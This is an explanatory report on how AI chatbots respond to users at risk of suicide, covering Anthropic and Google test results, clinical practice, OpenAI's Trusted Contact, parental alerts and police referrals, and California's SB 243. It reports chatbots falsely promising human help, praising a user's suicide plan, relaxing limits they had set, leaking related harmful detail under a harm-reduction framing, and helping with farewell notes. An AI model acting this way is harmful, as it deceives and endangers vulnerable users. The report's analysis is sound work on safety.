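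A false alarm does little harm under this design, because a novelist who sees the banner can ignore it and keep writing. Anthropic can therefore show the banner on weaker evidence than a company would need before ending a conversation. But the user still reads whatever the model writes next, so the design depends heavily on the model's replies.

The table gives the percentage of appropriate or harmless responses in Anthropic's own tests on suicide and self-harm. The later figures come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. In those tests, another Claude model played the user in the longer conversations, and a conversation passed only if the tested model behaved appropriately throughout.

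| Model | Report | Single risky message, no system prompt | Conversation, no system prompt | Conversation, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | December 2025 | 97.2 | 56 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | December 2025 | 98.7 | 78 | – |
| Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 98.6 | 86 | – |
| Sonnet 5 | September 2026 | 98.8 | 63 | 90 |
| Opus 5 | September 2026 | 99.3 | 69 | 90 |
| Fable 5 | September 2026 | 99.3 | 58 | 100 |
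| Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 99.3 | 60 | 94 |

Claude does far worse in conversations than on single messages. Fable 5.1's 60% score does not mean that it gave out method information in the other 40% of conversations. Anthropic said in December that its conversation tests also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing.

Without a system prompt, the 2026 models scored lower than Opus 4.5 had. Anthropic revises its tests between releases, so harder tests may explain part of the drop. But in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how the model responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm. It said changes to the app's system prompt had largely dealt with them.

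The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's conversation score from 60% to 94%, while refusals of harmless requests about suicide rose only from zero to 0.45%. Anthropic gives margins of error of 14 and 7 points for the two conversation scores. If these are 95% intervals, each score is about as precise as one from 45 independent conversations. That is enough to show that the prompt helps, but not that Fable 5, which had a perfect score in the app, was safer than Fable 5.1. A model with no failures in 45 conversations could still have a true failure rate of 8%.

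Anthropic's policy experts also read the conversations. Compared with Mythos 5, the new model was more likely to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts. It also avoided falsely promising that a call to a crisis line would never lead to contact with the emergency services. But it sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help, or mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services, in the same replies that directed them to human support. A user could reasonably take such a reply as a reason not to call. Anthropic changed the system prompt before launch, which partly fixed the problem.

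These results are for an older version. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, gave a mostly favourable assessment of how the Claude app handles crises. It used test accounts representing users aged 13 to 17, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude offered a way to call or text 988 from within the app and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. The nonprofit still advised teenagers not to use Claude for emotional support, reasoning that a general assistant cannot reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to help.

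### Gemini moves towards the same design

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* say that Gemini should not generate instructions for suicide. In February 2026, according to Saltz and Leibowicz, the app went further and replaced the conversation with crisis resources when a prompt scored high for self-harm risk. Stopping conversations protects only the people whose messages trigger the stop, and the app can't have done this consistently, because it answered most high-risk questions directly in Cantor and colleagues' test the next month.

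Google has since changed the design. Its *An update on our mental health work* describes an interface that lets a user in a potential crisis call, text or chat with a hotline in one touch, an option that stays visible for the rest of the conversation once it appears. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google has also trained Gemini not to agree with or reinforce false beliefs. CTV News reports that the company was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit alleging that Gemini had aided a user's suicide.

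The change was deliberate. HMP Global's *Behavioral Health AI Safety* (2026) summarises an interview in which Megan Jones Bell, Google's clinical director, explained why the company thinks simply shutting conversations down "could do more harm than good". She wants Gemini to connect users to help outside the app.

Keeping the helpline link on screen is sensible because someone who ignores it at first may want it later, but the link doesn't improve the chatbot's replies. Deccan Chronicle's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen’s Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that a girl exchanged thousands of messages with Gemini, many of them about anxiety, depression and suicide methods. If that is accurate, the quality of those replies mattered more than easy access to a hotline.

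### What clinicians do that a helpline number does not

Crisis workers start by asking about suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a method called Question, Persuade, Refer, which organisations teach to ordinary people as well as professionals. The helper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuades them to accept help, and then refers them to it. Research reviewed by Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that asking does not induce suicidal thoughts, as people often fear, and may reduce them.

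The answers can lead to a safety plan. The clinician and patient write it together, listing signs that a crisis is starting, things the patient can do to get through it, people who can support them and emergency contacts. The plan also covers means restriction, such as asking a relative to keep something out of reach. The patient can follow the plan later, when they may be alone and find it hard to think clearly.

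A clinician who can't provide enough care may then make a warm handoff, connecting the patient directly to the next helper instead of giving them a phone number, and staying until that helper arrives. ChatGPT falsely promised Zane Shamblin something close to this. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that moved suicidal users from the chatbot to direct human support.

Claude now offers part of this. Anthropic's help pages say that the banner may show a digital safety plan as well as helplines, and that Anthropic developed its guidance with ThroughLine and Koko, an online mental health service. Someone who will not call a stranger might still fill in a plan. But a person who fills it in alone has no clinician to notice problems, such as an unrealistic coping strategy or a sole contact who lives abroad. Anthropic says in its protocol on suicide risk that Claude is not intended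 to provide therapy, so clinical practice is a useful comparison but not a standard that Anthropic claims Claude meets.

Safety planning also complicates the case for strict filters. To help someone put distance between themselves and a means of suicide, a chatbot has to let them say that they have one. A filter that stops the conversation at any mention of a method would prevent this form of means restriction. The chatbot can ask who could look after the item that night without discussing how it works or what else the person might use.

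Referrals also work better when they fit what the person has already tried. The woman in NPR's report already had a therapist, so advice to find one would have added nothing. A chatbot could have helped her plan how to bring up her suicidal thoughts at the next appointment.

### Fewer invitations to talk as the risk grows

Judd and colleagues tested whether a model leaves room for this kind of conversation. They recruited 43 therapists and trainees to play five fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Each client disclosed seven risk factors for suicide, one per message. They included hopelessness, a diagnosis of depression and a past suicide attempt. The clinicians put every disclosure into their own words, and after each reply they recorded whether the model had done any of five things:

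- recognised the risk explicitly
- shown empathy or concern
- encouraged the client to seek support in general
- named a specific resource, such as a helpline
- invited the client to keep talking about it

Across 829 replies, the model almost always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It named a specific resource in 41% of replies and invited further discussion in only 14%.

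The invitations also became rarer. When a client disclosed past self-harm without suicidal intent in the first message, the model had an estimated 5% chance of inviting them to say more. When the same disclosure came in the seventh message, the chance was 0.8%. But over the same seven messages, the model became more likely to recognise the risk, with the odds rising by 62% roughly every two messages.

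The experiment cannot show why, because every message added a risk factor, so risk and conversation length increased together. The model may have offered fewer invitations because the risk rose, or it may offer fewer as any conversation continues. Comparing these conversations with seven-message conversations in which the user disclosed nothing new would help to separate the two explanations. Judd and colleagues also tested only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the risk factors, on only one model, and they caution that their rates may not apply to other models.

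Inviting the person to keep talking is also not always good. Counting invitations alone could have led to a high rating for Zane's last conversation, which included a game of questions about his death. Continued discussion helps only if the model uses it to explore what is keeping the person alive or to bring in someone else.

The five behaviours come from an earlier study, Santos and colleagues' *Evaluating the Clinical Safety of LLMs in Response to High-Risk Mental Health Disclosures* (2025). Three clinicians rated how several commercial models replied to single disclosures of many kinds. Judd and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as similarly inconsistent. They also reanalysed the clinicians' ratings with Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.73. Agreement was highest, at 0.82, on whether a reply named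 a specific resource, and lowest, at 0.64, on whether it recognised the risk. A company can therefore measure more reliably whether its chatbot named a resource than whether it recognised the risk, and may be tempted to improve only the first.

### The dispute over abrupt stops

Critics of abrupt stops focus first on what users learn when they say something they may never have said before and the conversation ends. Saltz and Leibowicz warn against this kind of abandonment. Judd and colleagues argue that even gradual withdrawal can feel like stigma and discourage people from seeking help again. The RAND team, whom Saltz and Leibowicz quote, wrote that a hotline referral may help but that a hard stop could also be "a missed opportunity".

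Ending the conversation may also teach people to hide what they mean. Someone who is cut off after speaking plainly can start a new conversation and hint instead, and models respond less well to hints. That person can also move to an app with weaker safeguards. These arguments rest on clinical experience and common sense. Judd and colleagues measured how a model behaved but didn't measure how people in crisis felt when it ended the conversation.

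The case for stopping is that staying with someone helps only if the helper is reliable. A therapist who stays can notice that the conversation is going badly and change course. A model may go along with it instead, and the September system card reports that Claude sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Ending the conversation at 11:40 p.m. would have left Zane alone, but it would have spared him four and a half hours with a chatbot that praised his plan.

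Anthropic tested whether a conversation that has already gone wrong can recover. It had newer Claude models continue real conversations in which users had expressed struggles with their mental health, suicide or self-harm, and which older Claude models had sometimes handled badly. The newer models treated the earlier replies as their own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. A good model can therefore often repair a bad conversation, which weakens the argument for automatically ending a conversation once it starts to drift.

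A similar test of sycophancy was less encouraging. Opus 4.5 corrected course in only 10% of conversations, and the best of the three models Anthropic tested did so in 37%. Anthropic had not selected the conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. The company attributes the low scores partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. That trade-off is especially difficult with a lonely person who has concluded that nobody would miss them, because they need pushback on that belief as well as the warmth that makes them want to keep talking.

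Whether a chatbot should continue the conversation depends on how well that product handles long conversations. By Anthropic's figures, about 6 in 100 risky conversations with Fable 5.1 in the Claude app would include inappropriate behaviour, compared with 40 in 100 for the same model without a system prompt. Continuing is much easier to defend at the lower rate. A developer who builds a companion app on the model without a system prompt and copies Claude's policy of continuing the conversation would lack the instructions that make that policy reasonably safe.

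A stop also doesn't have to be abrupt. In a warm handoff, the first helper leaves only after someone else has taken over. A chatbot could similarly keep talking, without discussing methods, until the user confirms they have reached a helpline or a friend. It would still need a fallback for users who never reach anyone.

### Refusing method information while staying

One compromise is for the chatbot to withhold method information but continue the conversation. OpenAI's safe completion works on a similar principle. The compromise avoids both abandoning the user and issuing the indiscriminate refusals that the RAND team found in Gemini in 2024. Three kinds of evidence suggest that it is harder than it sounds.

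A partial refusal can still give away harmful information. On harmful requests in general, Fable 5.1 without a system prompt tended to refuse the explicit question but then give practical detail about something closely related, framing the reply as harm reduction. Anthropic saw this mainly with illegal substances, and the app's system prompt substantially reduced it. Anthropic did not name suicide among the areas responsible for the lower score, but the same pattern would be dangerous there, because a caring explanation of why one thing is risky can amount to a comparison of methods.

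Chatbots should also withhold more than method information. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that leading models were less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly, but most were too willing to help with tasks such as farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent. A model can give this help without revealing anything about methods, so refusing method information has to be part of a wider rule against helping someone prepare to die.

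A model that continues the conversation may offer only sympathy. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The research it describes appears to be DistressBench. According to *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026), in 35% of the test conversations models recognised the distress but did not refer the user to help, most often in conversations with several turns. The figure is a share of conversations, although the headline presents it as a share of chatbots.

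Better detection alone may not fix this. In an experiment in *Risk and Refusal*, GPT-4o mini replied to Reddit posts that expressed suicidal ideation, and a language model judged that 37.7% of the replies showed signs of inattention. Adding a classification of the risk raised this to 55.1%, whereas written guidance on how to respond cut it to 1.2%. The guidance and the scoring may reward the same things, which could explain part of the drop. Still, the result agrees with Anthropic's, where written instructions also accounted for most of the difference.

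The compromise is still better supported than either alternative, at least for a product with good instructions and good results in long conversations. It keeps the person talking but withholds information about methods, consistent with means restriction. But the chatbot also has to disagree with the user's hopelessness, refuse to help with preparations and keep asking who else could be there.

### Whether people follow the referral

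All these tests count the referrals chatbots give, not the people who get help, so a chatbot could score perfectly on referrals even if most users ignored them. Anthropic's December post includes details of where the banner sends people, but no figure for how many people use it after seeing it.

The closest evidence comes from ordinary health care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research that found warm handoffs significantly more effective than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A banner resembles an electronic referral because the user has to take the next step alone, and by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment.

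Anthropic and Google are well placed to find out what works. Each could randomly show some users a banner that appears once and others a link that stays, then compare how many people open each one. Some of those people may never speak to anyone, so the companies would also need helplines to count how many reached a counsellor and how many hung up while waiting.

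## Telling another person: Trusted Contact, parental alerts and the police

A helpline banner leaves the next step to the user, who may never take it. Since May 2026, adults have been able to name someone for OpenAI to alert if their conversations with ChatGPT suggest a serious risk of suicide. Parents of some teenagers have been able to get similar alerts since September 2025. OpenAI also reports some users to the police, but the reason it gives is threats to other people.

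### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that works in six steps:

1. The user opens ChatGPT's settings and enters the details of one adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has one week to accept. The feature is inactive until they do.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for signs of a serious safety concern.
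4. If it finds them, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with that person directly and suggests ways to begin.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, with a target of under one hour.
6. If the reviewers agree that the concern may be serious, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app.

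The notice leaves out all details of the chat. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* reports that the notice begins with a statement that the user "may be going through a difficult time". The contact can then open a fuller explanation that the user discussed suicide. Leaving out the details protects the user's privacy, but the contact can't tell whether the user made a passing remark or described a detailed plan.

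OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* advises contacts to ask the user directly about suicide, listen, and perhaps offer to stay while the user calls a helpline. It tells them to call the emergency services if the user has a plan or cannot stay safe. Trusted Contact can therefore still lead to active rescue, but the contact makes that decision instead of OpenAI. The contact knows less about the conversation than the reviewers do, but may know the user far better and can phone them before calling the emergency services.

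The warning to the user addresses part of the problem in the Shamblin and Enneking cases, where ChatGPT allegedly falsely promised that other people would step in. OpenAI says in its help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* that if the user does not receive the warning, nobody will review the conversation for this purpose or notify the contact. But OpenAI does not describe a second message telling the user what the reviewers decided, so a user who receives the warning could wait for a call from a friend who was never notified.

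The warning also gives users a chance to remove their trusted contact, which they can do at any time, according to OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact*. The contact then receives a brief notice of the removal. OpenAI does not explain whether removal stops an alert that reviewers are already considering. To correct a contact's phone number, a user must remove the contact and invite them again, and the contact must accept before the feature works with the new details.

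The largest weakness of Trusted Contact is that people have to set it up in advance. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that someone in crisis may struggle with the setup. They would also have to wait for another person to accept, and the crisis might last only a few hours. OpenAI could reach more people by suggesting the feature when they open an account or first mention feeling low.

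A review within an hour would be fast enough for some emergencies but not others. If Trusted Contact had existed on Zane Shamblin's last night, his mention of farewell notes could have led to an alert about three hours before ChatGPT's last reply. The contact would have had to notice the message in the middle of the night, however. An alert prompted by his messages after 4 a.m. would almost certainly have come too late. OpenAI warns that Trusted Contact is not an emergency service.

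### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts cover teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's. Either can propose the link, and the other has to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains that software looks for signs that the teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team reviews the case. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out.

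Trusted Contact and parental alerts follow similar steps but differ in how the user consents. An adult chooses who will hear about a crisis and can change that choice. A teenager agrees to a parental link that also covers matters such as hours of use, and the alerts go to whoever manages the link. The teenager can end the link, but OpenAI then tells the parent.

OpenAI accepts that some parental alerts will be false alarms, saying it is better to alert a parent than to stay silent. That is easier to justify for a 14-year-old than for an adult, because parents are responsible for their children and can take practical steps at home, including limiting access to lethal means. An alert might have told Adam Raine's family what he had wanted them to learn from the sign in his room, but OpenAI introduced parental controls more than five months after his death.

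The alerts can't help a teenager with no linked parent, even if OpenAI correctly estimates their age. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that OpenAI has strengthened its age prediction, which moves more young users into a restricted version of ChatGPT. This may improve the replies they receive, but it doesn't give OpenAI a way to contact their parents.

In October 2026, Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, also covered a report that found the alerts sometimes fail. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens the same month and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, reports that the promised guardrails did not work as described.

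A parent may get no alert about a child in danger because the software missed the danger, a reviewer judged it less serious than it was, or the message did not arrive. Each failure needs a different fix. A parent who hears nothing cannot tell whether the system failed or the child is safe, and may even worry less, assuming that OpenAI would have told them.

Other large AI companies mostly leave it to the user to contact someone. Claude's banner and Gemini's hotline button make that easier, but neither alerts a friend. Saltz and Leibowicz list parental controls at Google and a children's mode at xAI, which mainly restrict what a child can do. Claude has no teenage accounts to link to a parent's, but Anthropic could still offer adults something like Trusted Contact.

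### What OpenAI tells the police

Looking for suicidal users is fairly new for OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes an earlier period when the company's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not search conversations for signs of self-harm.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. It added that it might refer a case if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others.

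A month later, OpenAI said it might make an exception for teenagers. It was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. Sam Altman had said that calling the authorities in such a case "may be very reasonable", according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. OpenAI had no written policy on this at that point.

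OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gives a firmer rule on violence, under which the company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For self-harm, the document describes helplines, encouragement to seek help and alerts to parents, but doesn't mention the police. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any change to its August 2025 position on adults, or to have made the possible exception for teenagers a published rule.

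According to the Trusted Contact help page, OpenAI may share information related to trusted contacts with authorities when necessary to protect someone's safety. This allows the company to act in an extreme case, but it is a policy on handling data, not a commitment to send help. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no AI company that referred self-harm cases to the police.

### What changed after Tumbler Ridge

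On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 without telling the police. The Lethbridge Herald (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees had raised concerns, and quotes a police statement that OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack.

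In a letter explaining the decision to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that software had detected the account and people had reviewed it (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers had not found the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. Under its newer rules, OpenAI would refer the same account.

OpenAI had made some of the changes before the attack. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun refining its criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts several months earlier. Users no longer had to discuss a target, a means and a time before the company could treat a threat as imminent. After the attack, OpenAI promised direct points of contact with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds in its software.

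The promise about returning users was made because OpenAI's systems had also missed a second account, which the company discovered after the attacker's name became public. A ban doesn't necessarily stop someone from using the product, and it doesn't alert anyone outside the company to the danger.

All these changes concern violence against others. They make OpenAI more willing to call the police about a user, but don't commit it to doing so when the user is a danger only to themselves. The attack also increased political pressure. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *OpenAI sued by mother of Montréal woman who died by suicide* that Canada introduced a bill that June to hold chatbot providers liable for harms.

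OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not say how many had led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters. More referrals could mean more danger, better detection or a lower threshold for referral, and a single total can't show which.

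In one case that OpenAI pointed to, Brazilian authorities held a farmer for 54 days after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. He was accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see what he was responding to. Leaving out the replies could also mislead officers about a suicidal user, for example by making a character's words in a story look like the user's own.

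### The number of false alarms

Any system for reporting suicide risk among ChatGPT users has to handle a very large number of people. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Its year-old estimate is that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If that rate still applies, that is 1.8 million people a week.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. These error rates are assumptions, since OpenAI has not published its own. Each week, the detector would correctly flag 1.62 million people and wrongly flag about 1.2 million. About 57% of these roughly 2.8 million flags would be correct, and reviewers would have some 16,800 to assess every hour.

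The share of alerts that are false alarms depends heavily on how often the detector flags people who are not at risk. The table changes only that rate and keeps the detection rate at 90%.

| Share of other users wrongly flagged | Correct flags a week | Wrong flags a week | Share correct | Flags an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.62 million | 0.12 million | 93% | 10,400 |
| 0.1% | 1.62 million | 1.20 million | 57% | 16,800 |
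| 0.5% | 1.62 million | 5.99 million | 21% | 45,300 |

Even a very accurate detector would flag more cases than a small team could review. At five minutes a case, 16,800 cases an hour would occupy 1,400 reviewers around the clock. With 40-hour weeks, OpenAI would need about 5,900 reviewers. This calculation counts each person only once a week, though some people would set off many flags. The Pulitzer Center describes a tiny group that already could not keep up.

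OpenAI can reduce the work by reviewing only the most serious cases, but it would then miss more people. Making the feature optional also reduces it. If 1% of users had a trusted contact and those users resembled everyone else, there would be 168 cases an hour, enough to occupy 14 reviewers at a time. People who enrol may well be at higher risk than average, which would mean more cases to review, but a larger share of them would be correct.

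A correct flag also doesn't mean the person is likely to die by suicide. Of 100 flags in the main example, 57 would concern people who had shown explicit signs. If Robert Litman's estimate of three or four deaths per 100 people at high risk applied to them, about two of the 100 flags would concern someone who went on to die by suicide.

How much this matters depends on what the company does with a flag. A phone call from a friend could help many of the other 98, because people can be in terrible distress without being about to die. A police visit is much harder to justify at those odds. OpenAI made a little more than two referrals a day over violence. If it sent the police for one in every 1,000 flags in the example, they would make about 400 visits a day.

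### The case for telling someone

Someone who wants to die may tell only a chatbot. NPR reports that the parents of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided only in ChatGPT, knew she was anxious and sleeping badly. She had left her job and was looking for another, which seemed to explain her symptoms, and by Thanksgiving she had used the word "depression". An alert would have told her parents that she wanted to die, which would have changed how they understood the other signs.

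Referring the user to help may not be enough in such a case, because the user can keep declining. Arthur Evans, the chief executive of the American Psychological Association, supports Trusted Contact, arguing that social connection protects people in distress. A user who has named a contact in advance doesn't have to find the energy to ask for help during a crisis.

The argument for alerting someone is strongest when danger is imminent. A person who has the means at hand and has said when they will act may not be alive the next day to read a better reply. Privacy also matters less to someone who would be glad after the crisis that a friend had called. Many people survive suicidal crises, but a company can't know in advance which users would later approve of the interruption.

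Clinicians face the same choice and sometimes have to break confidentiality. They have a duty of care, and the law limits when and how they may act. Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether AI should have a similar duty when a user is in imminent danger. If millions of people use chatbots in place of therapists, it seems odd to require only therapists to respond to a suicide plan.

The comparison with therapists supports some duty to act, but not necessarily the same duty a therapist has. A therapist can question the patient, use a structured assessment and explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, while a reviewer at OpenAI sees text from a stranger and may have only minutes to judge it. In a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it had no general duty to warn and could not have known what the attacker planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI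 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### The case against

Active rescue can hurt the person it is meant to protect. A police visit can endanger members of some minorities. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that someone whom professionals have labelled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress, and may then be harmed within the mental health system. Police may also arrive after the crisis has passed and cause a new one.

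People who fear a police visit may hide their suicidal thoughts. Saltz and Leibowicz use a model in which a person must recognise a problem, disclose it, get a referral and gain access to care, and can drop out at any stage. Fear of being hospitalised against their will already stops many people from disclosing. If they stop telling the chatbot too, the company gets no warning and the chatbot can't suggest help.

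Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 people would tell a chatbot about their suicidal thoughts if they were sure it would not report them, and that it would persuade ten of them to contact someone. If the prospect of reporting kept 30 of the 100 from telling it, the chatbot would persuade only seven at the same rate, and alerts would have to help at least three more people to make up the loss. If the prospect of reporting deterred only five, the loss would be half a person on average, and reporting would be much easier to defend. Nobody has published the real figures for ChatGPT.

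The danger can also come from home. A parent may respond to an alert with anger or violence, or the teenager, in explaining it, may reveal something they had good reason to hide. Trusted Contact largely avoids this for adults because they choose who is alerted, although a controlling partner could pressure them into choosing the wrong person. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring letting teenagers name an emergency contact, with parental oversight, but Trusted Contact launched for adults only, so a teenager cannot choose to have OpenAI alert an aunt or a teacher instead of a parent.

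The broadest objection is surveillance. To find the few users in danger, a company has to scan the conversations of many others, and reviewers then read the flagged ones, including those of people who were never at risk. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, chatbots lack protections equivalent to those in American health privacy law, and users often don't know how long a company keeps their disclosures or what else it does with them. Once a company can find suicidal users and identify them to others, governments may also ask it to find and report other kinds of people.

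### What crisis lines and Facebook suggest

Crisis lines have faced the same choice for decades, and their experience suggests that counsellors can usually keep someone safe with that person's cooperation. Gould and colleagues (2016) studied almost 500 calls to American crisis centres from people whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. Counsellors gained the caller's cooperation in about three quarters of the calls and sent emergency services without it in about a quarter. The 988 Lifeline says that under 2% of all its contacts involve emergency services.

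These figures support trying persuasion first, but they come from calls answered by trained people who could hear the caller and ask questions, and the callers had chosen to contact a crisis line. The figures do not show how many of the people who received an unwanted visit would otherwise have died, or how many never called again. Someone on a crisis line can stay with the caller until help arrives, whereas OpenAI's reviewers do not join the conversation.

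Facebook provides a closer precedent for automated detection. In 2017 it began using software to look for signs of suicide risk in posts and live videos. Reviewers checked what the software flagged and could alert local emergency services. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the system had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people in a year.

That total shows that a company can run such a system on a large scale, but not that the system saves lives. Some of the people reached may have been in no danger, and others might have received help anyway from friends who saw the same posts. Facebook did not launch the system in the European Union, where privacy law is stricter. Most Facebook posts already have an audience, so an alert about one reveals less than an alert about a conversation the user believed was private.

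The evidence for alerting a contact chosen by the user is therefore stronger than the evidence for calling the police. A chosen contact can try persuasion first, as crisis counsellors do, and a mistaken alert usually leads only to an awkward conversation. Police visits remain defensible as a last resort when death seems imminent and nobody else can reach the user. A company should tell users that it may call the police before they confide in its chatbot, and should call only after a trained person has tried to speak to the user.

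OpenAI could test whether Trusted Contact works by inviting a random group of users to enrol and comparing them with similar users who received no invitation. It could count how many contacts reached the person and how quickly, and survey both groups about later crises. It could also check whether the invited group became less willing to mention suicide. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not said which figures it will include.

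## Legal duties: California's SB 243 and other laws

OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact and parental alerts voluntarily and could withdraw them, but several governments now impose duties that a company can't drop. The best-known law is California's Senate Bill 243 (SB 243), which covers companion chatbots. It took effect on 1 January 2026, after the conversations of Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin and Sewell Setzer.

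### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) places its main duty on operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. An operator may not let its chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol "for preventing the production" of content about suicide, suicidal ideation or self-harm. The protocol must at least refer users to a crisis line or text service when they express suicidal ideation or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

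When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images and suggestions. But the law doesn't require operators to find out users' ages. If ChatGPT's memory did store that Adam Raine was 16, that would be good evidence that the operator knew his age. It is less clear whether an operator "knows" that a user is a minor when its software only estimates that they probably are.

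From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and how they respond to suicidal ideation. The reports must not identify any users, and the office will publish data from them.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. If a chatbot failed 50 times to refer the same user to help, the minimum damages could be $1,000 if the defective protocol counts as one violation, or $50,000 if each missed referral counts separately. Families can still bring other claims, such as negligence and product liability.

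An operator can have a protocol and still fail a particular user. In 2025, OpenAI already had written rules against giving out method information, and ChatGPT allegedly broke them for months. An operator could argue that SB 243 only requires it to maintain a protocol. An injured user could reply that a protocol that keeps failing is not one "for preventing" such content. The user's reading fits the law's purpose better, but the operator's is closer to the text, and no court appears to have decided the question.

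SB 243 also doesn't define suicide content. Any sensible reading of the term includes method information, but a broad one would also include a chatbot asking whether the user is thinking of suicide, which is how crisis workers begin. The section on annual reports adds to the problem by requiring operators to describe their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions with the user". Taken literally, this means the chatbot must stop abruptly when suicide comes up, a response that many clinicians criticise.

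Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, campaigned for the bill. In a press release from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Padilla, she said that companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to a child or vulnerable person about suicide or help anyone plan a suicide. Cautious companies may well stop their chatbots from discussing suicide at all, but requiring them to maintain a protocol can't guarantee that a chatbot will never help someone plan one.

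### Long conversations and the annual count

The three-hour reminder is SB 243's only rule based on conversation length, and it applies only to known minors. Operators don't have to assess messages in combination, keep track of what a user disclosed in earlier conversations, have a person review a conversation or alert anyone. They must refer a user to help when the user "expresses" suicidal ideation, so signs of risk that emerge only across several messages may never trigger the duty.

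SB 243's requirement that operators use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation might go further than its other clauses, because a filter that scores each message separately is hard to justify given the evidence about long conversations. But the law gives the Office of Suicide Prevention no express power to reject an operator's method.

The number of referrals is also a poor measure of safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help. If those replies had counted as referral notices under SB 243, his conversations would have looked like evidence of compliance.

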